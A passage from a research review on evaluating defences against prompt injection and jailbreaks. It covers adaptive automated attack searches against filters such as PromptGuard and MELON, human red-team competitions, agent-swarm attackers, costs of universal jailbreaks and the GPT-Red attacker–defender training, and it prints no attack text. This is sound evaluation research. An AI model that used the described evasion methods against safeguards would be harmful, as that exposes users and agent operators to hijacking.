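| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94%, but 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 76% or 95% for MELON |

The figures for separate filters come from Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filter attached. The MELON figures come from a Llama model, and the higher one is for an attacker who knew how the defence worked. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. Because the benchmarks differ, Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers.

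For eight set-ups, they also compared AgentDojo's fixed attack text with an automated search in which a language model keeps revising the text based on the results. The search had up to 800 tries at each scenario, and one success was enough.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
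| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed text failed in every scenario even with no defence. A researcher who tested any of these defences with that text and model would have recorded perfect robustness, even if the defence did nothing.

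With Spotlighting, the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 47%, so the defence may have helped there, but it did almost nothing for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini. This is plausible because results varied a lot between runs, but they didn't test it. PIGuard also lowered the search's success rate on both models, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

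They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the automated search, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search, because 20 people with independent 20% chances at each scenario would together break about 99% of them. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also had only one run at each scenario, without restarts.

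The collective figure is still the relevant one for a defence that many people will attack. It also shows that the automated search missed at least 31% of the breakable scenarios.

### Results since then

Other teams have attacked some of the same defences, with lower success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on the small model Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across defences, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them still succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is well below the figures from Nasr and colleagues, but the models and attacks differed, so the gap doesn't show that the defences had improved.

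*Locks Tested Without Burglars* used AI coding assistants to attack the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, and raised attack success by up to 50–60%. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had already broken eight prompt injection defences in 2025, with success rates above 50% against each.

Defences that act outside the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code checked replies before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacker built on earlier attempts, so these were not independent trials, but the other defences failed against the same kind of attacker.

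*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) re-tested Progent, which applies fixed rules to each action an agent tries to take. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, written with Progent in mind, succeeded 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as an ordinary one, so the lower rate suggests that this one was weak. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and a single hand-written template, and they describe the result as consistent with Progent being a harder target, not as proof of it.

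Some researchers who propose defences now limit their claims in advance. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only against static attacks. Its developers tried an adaptive attack, but the attack never got feedback it could use to improve. They left the result out of their evidence because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". No adaptive attack could refute their claim, but the claim is of limited use to a company that expects attackers to adapt.

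Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, re-tested models themselves rather than defences added to them. Their targets included recent Gemini models, on which attacks from an earlier human competition succeeded less than 1% of the time. The attackers were teams of AI agents, which had 150 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust target, teams built on weaker models succeeded in almost none of the scenarios, so a developer with access only to those attackers would have seen an almost perfect score. Teams built on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios.

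These rates don't apply directly to Google's products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and a model may be more willing to take those than harmful ones.

### What re-tests of chosen defences can establish

A claim of worst-case robustness covers every attack within the stated limits. If a paper reports that a classifier keeps 80% accuracy under attack, one attack within those limits that lowers accuracy to 30% refutes the claim. This is true whether the re-testers picked the defence at random or because it looked weak.

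The attack must stay within the limits of what the defence claimed. For example, one of the nine defences from 2018 measured a property called local intrinsic dimensionality to detect altered images. The researchers who proposed it told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence, but their paper argued that the detector was hard to evade, and the re-test contradicted that.

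An attack text that worked once against a language model may fail when rerun. A single success proves that the defence can fail, but not that the same text will reliably beat it.

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how many defences are weak, because they didn't choose the 12 at random. If they had, we could be 95% confident that the same attackers would break at least 78% of all defences. They left out a group of defences, including one called CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was guaranteed to fail against these in most of the selected scenarios. They stated this reason openly, and added that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Still, they broke 12 out of 12 partly because they left out defences that would have held.

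Suppose a share β of all defences is breakable, and re-testers are w times as likely to pick a breakable defence as a sound one. The expected share broken among the defences they pick is

wβ ÷ (wβ + 1 − β)

If 60% of defences are breakable and re-testers are four times as likely to pick a breakable defence as one that would hold, they will break about 86% of the ones they pick. If they leave out every defence that would hold, they will break 100% of their picks, whatever the share of breakable defences overall.

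Picking one defence per idea, as Tramèr and colleagues did, can make the share of broken defences look too low or too high. If 20 of 25 defences share one idea and the other five each use a different one, re-testers would test six. If only the shared idea fails, they break one of the six (17%), although 80% of all the defences are broken. If only the shared idea holds, they break five of the six (83%), although the true share is 20%.

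The 2018 re-test avoids this problem because Athalye and colleagues tested every defence that met their criteria. They fully or partly broke seven of the nine defences of that type at that conference, so the share is exact for that group. Applying it to other years or to defences with proofs would need a separate argument.

Adversarial training of image classifiers kept some of its robustness when it was re-tested in 2018, so the re-tests don't show that building a robust model is hopeless. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 47%, though, far below the 95% that a normal classifier scores on unaltered pictures. It mainly protects against the kind of change used in training, and researchers had found it hard to apply to larger and more varied image collections. Nasr and colleagues say that it works only when the training process keeps generating new attacks against the current model.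 The three trained defences in their study used weak attacks or attacks prepared in advance, so the failure of these defences doesn't rule out training language models against continually updated, stronger attacks.

### How much effort should the attacker get?

Athalye and colleagues say it isn't meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. If an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, they consider the two defences equally robust. Nasr and colleagues also assume a well-resourced attacker, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They would accept a defence that takes more computation to break than anyone has, but not one that can be broken in a few days on rented hardware.

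*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits competing attacks to the same number of queries because real attackers have to pay for queries, and repeated suspicious ones may expose them. *Fair ASR* (2026) also calls for equal budgets, since success rates depend strongly on the number of tries. In the Gemini re-test, raising the budget from 150 tries to 320 increased the number of scenarios in which the strongest attacker succeeded from 13 to 34 against Gemini 4 Argon, and from 66 to 90 against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

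Attacks can also fail because the attacker lacks direct access to the target model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks prepared on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attacker who could query GPT-5 directly succeeded in 30% of cases within four attempts.

This objection is weaker against the 2025 results than the phrase "unlimited budget" suggests. When the automated search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Most attackers could send that many. An operator who noticed and blocked repeated attempts might still stop them, but only if the attacker had to practise on the operator's own system. If the product was widely available, the attacker could practise on a private account.

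Even a defence that eventually fails can be worth having if it makes attacks expensive. *TRACE* (2026) measures this as

cost per success = average effort per target ÷ attack success rate

and divides the result by the same cost without the defence. The human competition of 2025 provides an example if we count each submission as one unit of effort. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. The cost therefore rose from about nine submissions per success to 250, or roughly 28 times. With GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, however, success went from 1.9% to 2.4%, so MELON saved the attacker a little work, if it made any difference. Someone reading only that people beat MELON in the end would miss both results.

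Whether a higher cost deters attackers depends on what they gain and how often they need a new attack. A 28-fold increase matters much less to someone who can reuse one attack thousands of times than to someone who needs a new one for every victim.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable attack that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could only estimate a minimum cost for those two. Costs differed by more than a hundredfold across the models.

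That difference would matter to an attacker with little money or patience who could not switch to the cheaper model. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so their minimum costs apply only to an attacker who follows their method. An adaptive attacker might find a universal jailbreak at a lower cost.

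## Repeated rounds between attackers and defenders

When an attack breaks a defence, its developers can train the next version on that attack. The attack then fails, and the new version looks robust even if a slightly different attack would still work. Test sets go through the same cycle when researchers collect one model's mistakes, train the next model on them, and then collect the new model's mistakes.

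### Where selection enters the cycle

1. Attackers try many inputs on a current model and keep the ones that work. Some worked by luck, and the rest suit that model's particular weaknesses.
2. Researchers gather these inputs into a shared set. It covers only the weaknesses that somebody looked for and reported.
3. Developers train a new model on the set, or on attacks like those in it, and release the version that resists them best.
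4. Evaluators run the set on the new model. Most of the attacks fail, and the evaluators report that the model is robust.
5. Attackers look for inputs that work on the new model, and the cycle begins again.

The fourth step tests the new model on the weaknesses that its training has just targeted. Suppose the set covers a share c of the old model's weaknesses, and training fixes a share f of those and a share g of the others. The set's success rate falls from 100% to 1 − f. An attacker who tries one of the old weaknesses at random now succeeds with probability

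1 − [c · f + (1 − c) · g]

If the set covers 20% of the weaknesses, and training fixes 95% of those but only 10% of the others, attacks from the old set succeed 5% of the time and the new attacker succeeds 73% of the time. The gap depends mostly on g, the share of weaknesses outside the set that training fixes. If g were also 95%, the old set would give an accurate estimate of the new attacker's success rate.

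Mehrbakhsh and colleagues call the equivalent problem in test sets "adversarial benchmark contamination". The failures of earlier systems determine what goes into a new benchmark, and the benchmark then influences the systems people build and test on it.

### Old attacks on new models

Attack sets can become less effective as models change. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, in plain form and then reworked with 11 known jailbreak techniques. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rise averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

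Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for those three. The models may be robust, they may not have understood the reworked prompts, or the automatic judges may have made mistakes. The models may also have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, regardless of what the prompts requested. In that case, the result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to a new attack that looks different. Evaluators could check by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak formats and counting the refusals. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret, so developers can't train on the exact texts, but they can still train on the techniques, which were already widely known.

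*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer ones. It attributes the decline to better safety training. That may be right, but training aimed at those particular methods would produce the same decline. Running newly invented attacks on the same 12 models would help separate the two explanations. Model size also complicates the comparison, since small models sometimes resist a complicated jailbreak only because they can't follow its instructions.

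In the 2026 tests of Anthropic's models, the tree search succeeded on at least eight times as many requests as the fixed disguises on Opus 4.8, and at least 23 times as many on Fable 5. The difference in the attacks' ages can't explain the whole gap, because only the search gets feedback from the model.

A third attack in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* also gets no feedback, but it uses a model to write new text for every request, with persuasion techniques such as an appeal to authority. It succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.4% of requests to Fable 5, but on 7.6% of requests to the newer Fable 5.1. The later test used a newer attacking model, so Fable 5.1 may not be that much weaker than Fable 5. Either way, a known technique can still work on a new model when the text is new.

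Evaluators can keep an attack set up to date by adding attacks as people publish them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) automates turning papers into runnable attacks. Of the 30 attacks it reproduced, 20 had success rates of at least 50% on six or more of the ten models tested. Sets that leave out recent attacks would miss some of these weaknesses. But even an up-to-date set contains only published attacks, and developers can read the same papers.

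### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Research on image classifiers had a different problem. Each team chose the attacks used to test its own defence and often set them up badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. Three use the gradient, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that doesn't need it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

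Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, and they run the test themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. This makes results comparable, but it also means developers know the test in advance. A team can run AutoAttack on every draft of its defence and submit the one that scores best, which may be a draft whose weaknesses AutoAttack happens to miss.

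RobustBench excludes defences that leave no gradient, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure on each input, because these often only hide the gradient. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, since a good defence of an excluded type can't appear on it.

The second safeguard is a warning that AutoAttack gives when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient attacks, so if it breaks images that they missed, the gradient attacks probably had a problem. Croce and colleagues based the rule on a model whose paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one cut it to 7.4%.

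RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. In the 2021 version of the leaderboard, this figure was within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's for the top three models. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extra tests came from the developers of those models and combined AutoAttack with one other attack. The column also depends on volunteers, and it repeats AutoAttack's figure if nobody has tried an adaptive attack on a model. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside attacks, and Croce and colleagues say people didn't submit them often enough.

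*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also questions the choice of AutoAttack as the standard. It found that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect, and that other existing attacks do better once a simple defence is in place. So the strongest attack against the leaderboard's models isn't necessarily the strongest against a system that screens its inputs.

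Attacks can be overfitted too. Researchers had tested many new attacks on the same two well-known defended models, and on one of those models the best attack led the second best by only 0.03 points. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks were overfitted to those two models, and they published more than 80 other models for testing attacks more widely.

### How far can repeated rounds take a model?

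Writing new test questions against the latest model is the equivalent of an adaptive attack. Adversarial NLI used this method for three rounds. *Dynabench* (2021) extended it to an open web platform, where people write examples against the best current models in repeated rounds. The hope was that models would improve faster than they do on a fixed benchmark.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how much improvement such rounds can guarantee. In their basic design, developers fit a model to ordinary data, and annotators find its errors. The organisers mix those errors with the original data in equal parts, and the developers fit a second model to the mixture. Each later round adds the newest model's errors in the same way. At the end, all the models vote on each question.

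The analysis generously assumes that developers always get the error on the current mixture down to some small level ε, and that annotators always return a perfectly representative sample of the model's errors. It also assumes that data is unlimited, every label is correct, and a perfect model exists.

Three rounds then reduce the error of the vote to the order of ε². The reasoning is short if the original data match the task:

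- The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of the task.
- Its errors make up half of the second mixture, so the second model repeats at most a share 2ε of them. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2ε² of the task.
- The same argument shows that the third model shares errors with the first on at most 3ε² of the task, and with the second on at most 6ε².
- The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most 11ε² of the task.

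If each model has an error of 1% on its own mixture, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can remain at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds there are and however the organisers weight the data. This is because models can forget earlier rounds. After 100 rounds with equal weights, each round's errors make up about 1% of the mixture, so a model with 1% error on the mixture could get everything from one earlier round wrong.

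This is a worst case, and some sequences of models could do much better. Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 images and 50 times on SNLI sentence pairs. They kept only examples that one model had already classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error still levelled off above zero. On the images, runs that started badly tended to stay bad, which suggests that continuing them would not have helped. The models were small, so their error levels don't indicate how well current models would do.

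Wrong or arbitrary labels worsen the problem. Suppose 5% of examples have random yes-or-no labels, and a model gets half of those wrong and 1% of the rest. The randomly labeled examples then make up about 72% of the errors that annotators collect, just as filtering concentrates wrong answer keys. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels exceeds ε, such examples can make up a substantial part of the mixture, and models may then do badly on ordinary examples.

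They also studied a more complex design. The organisers run the three-round process, treat its vote as a single model, collect that model's errors, and use them to start another three-round process. After three such processes, a final vote combines the three results. This guarantees an error of the order of ε³, and they prove that the design can't guarantee an error below ε³/2. Ignoring the constants, an ε of 1% gives one error in a million instead of one in 10,000. The design requires nine consecutive rounds of model building.

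These guarantees concern the average error on a fixed task, so they give much less protection against an attacker, who searches for errors instead of meeting them at random.

### Does training on failures make models better?

Training on adversarially written examples could teach a model the general skill it lacks, or only how to handle examples of that kind. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this by randomly assigning online workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and got the same base pay, and the first two got a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

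For the BERT comparison, they built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of the same workers' questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third came from the workers who had no model to fool. The table shows how often RoBERTa, which was not used to collect the questions, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

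| Training questions | Questions written to fool RoBERTa | SQuAD | BioASQ (biomedical) | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model involved | 12.8% | 66.4% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 21.3% | 65.4% | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 21.9% | 60.0% | 35.6% | 34.1% |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on adversarial tests, including DROP, which other researchers had built by a similar method. It usually hurt performance on ordinary tests. BERT did significantly better when trained on standard questions than on adversarial ones on nine of 12 outside datasets, and on six of those the difference was more than ten points.

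The last two rows separate the effect of asking people to fool a model from the effect of keeping only their successes. On SQuAD and BioASQ, RoBERTa lost about one point when it was trained on questions from writers trying to fool BERT, and about five more when it was trained only on the questions that did fool BERT. Keeping only those questions therefore caused most of the loss on these two tests. Wrong answers may explain part of it, because this selection concentrates them and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Combining the adversarial questions with 23,100 ordinary ones reduced the loss on many of the tests.

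Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), on the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage. One group of workers wrote statements with no model, a second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that was retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements about the same ten passages, and about 7,000 per group remained after at least three other people checked each statement. The test set was nearly 1,000 statements that experts wrote about those passages without using a model.

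The ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds, but the adversarial data later overtook it. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against the changing model scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value in the long run.

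Part of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa. ALBERT, a different model, scored 85.8% when trained on the adversarial statements and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary ones. That is 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. On two outside tests of the same task, models trained on any of the three datasets did about as well as the original model, which was trained on none of them.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Wallace and colleagues checked every example, continued for longer, and used the same passages for training and testing. They found a clear gain on those passages and none elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues found gains on adversarial tests and frequent losses elsewhere. In neither study did adversarial examples bring a general improvement on tests from outside the collection process. (The crossover after four rounds doesn't contradict the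 three-round theory either, since each round of the theory has unlimited data and these had 550 statements per group.)

### Training attackers and defenders together

People write attacks too slowly to keep up with a model in training, so some developers use a second model as the attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains the attacker and defender together, because a defender trained on a fixed dataset remains vulnerable to attacks that the dataset doesn't contain. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model plays both roles. When only the attacker learned, its attacks drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, but they stayed more varied when the defender learned too.

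Eric Wallace, who led the 20-round study, later helped lead a much larger project at OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking agent trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. In a typical exercise, GPT-Red is allowed to change one piece of untrusted content that the defender will read, such as an email. It tests drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds without breaking the rules, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes its original task.

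In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Training it against many defenders with different strengths made it look for each one's weaknesses. A narrow attacker also gives the defender a narrow range of attacks to train on.

The success rate during this kind of training can't show whether the defender is becoming robust, because both sides are changing. A steady 20% could mean both are improving or neither is. Wallace and colleagues therefore saved versions of both from different stages of one training run and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly all defenders, and early attackers did poorly against later defenders.

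OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results for prompt injections hidden in outside content depend heavily on which attacks the evaluators used:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Did the attacker have access to GPT-5.6? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from a 2025 competition | No | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Yes | Under 4% |
| Strong GPT-Red attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | Not stated | 11% to almost 50% |

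Someone who ran only the old human attacks would conclude that GPT-5.6 was completely robust. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers different tasks, and grading errors account for some of the apparent successes. But it shows that the training carried over only partly to attacks and tasks that GPT-5.6 had not seen.

None of the three results shows how GPT-5.6 would do against a new attacker from outside the loop. The human attackers were outsiders, but they wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed. GPT-Red had access to the finished model, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned its style. For example, GPT-Red often writes text that imitates the defender's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of direct attacks of this kind, which are placed in the conversation itself, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This is a large improvement against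 a strong attack, but GPT-Red had used that attack throughout the later part of its training.

GPT-Red found more successful attacks than people had in the competition's scenarios, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean it is better than people in general, who may think of scenarios or types of attack that it doesn't try. A fairer test of GPT-5.6 would give people, or an agent from another developer, access to the finished model and count only attacks that they write for it. In the closest outside result so far, Timm and colleagues failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result concerns harmful requests rather than prompt injections.
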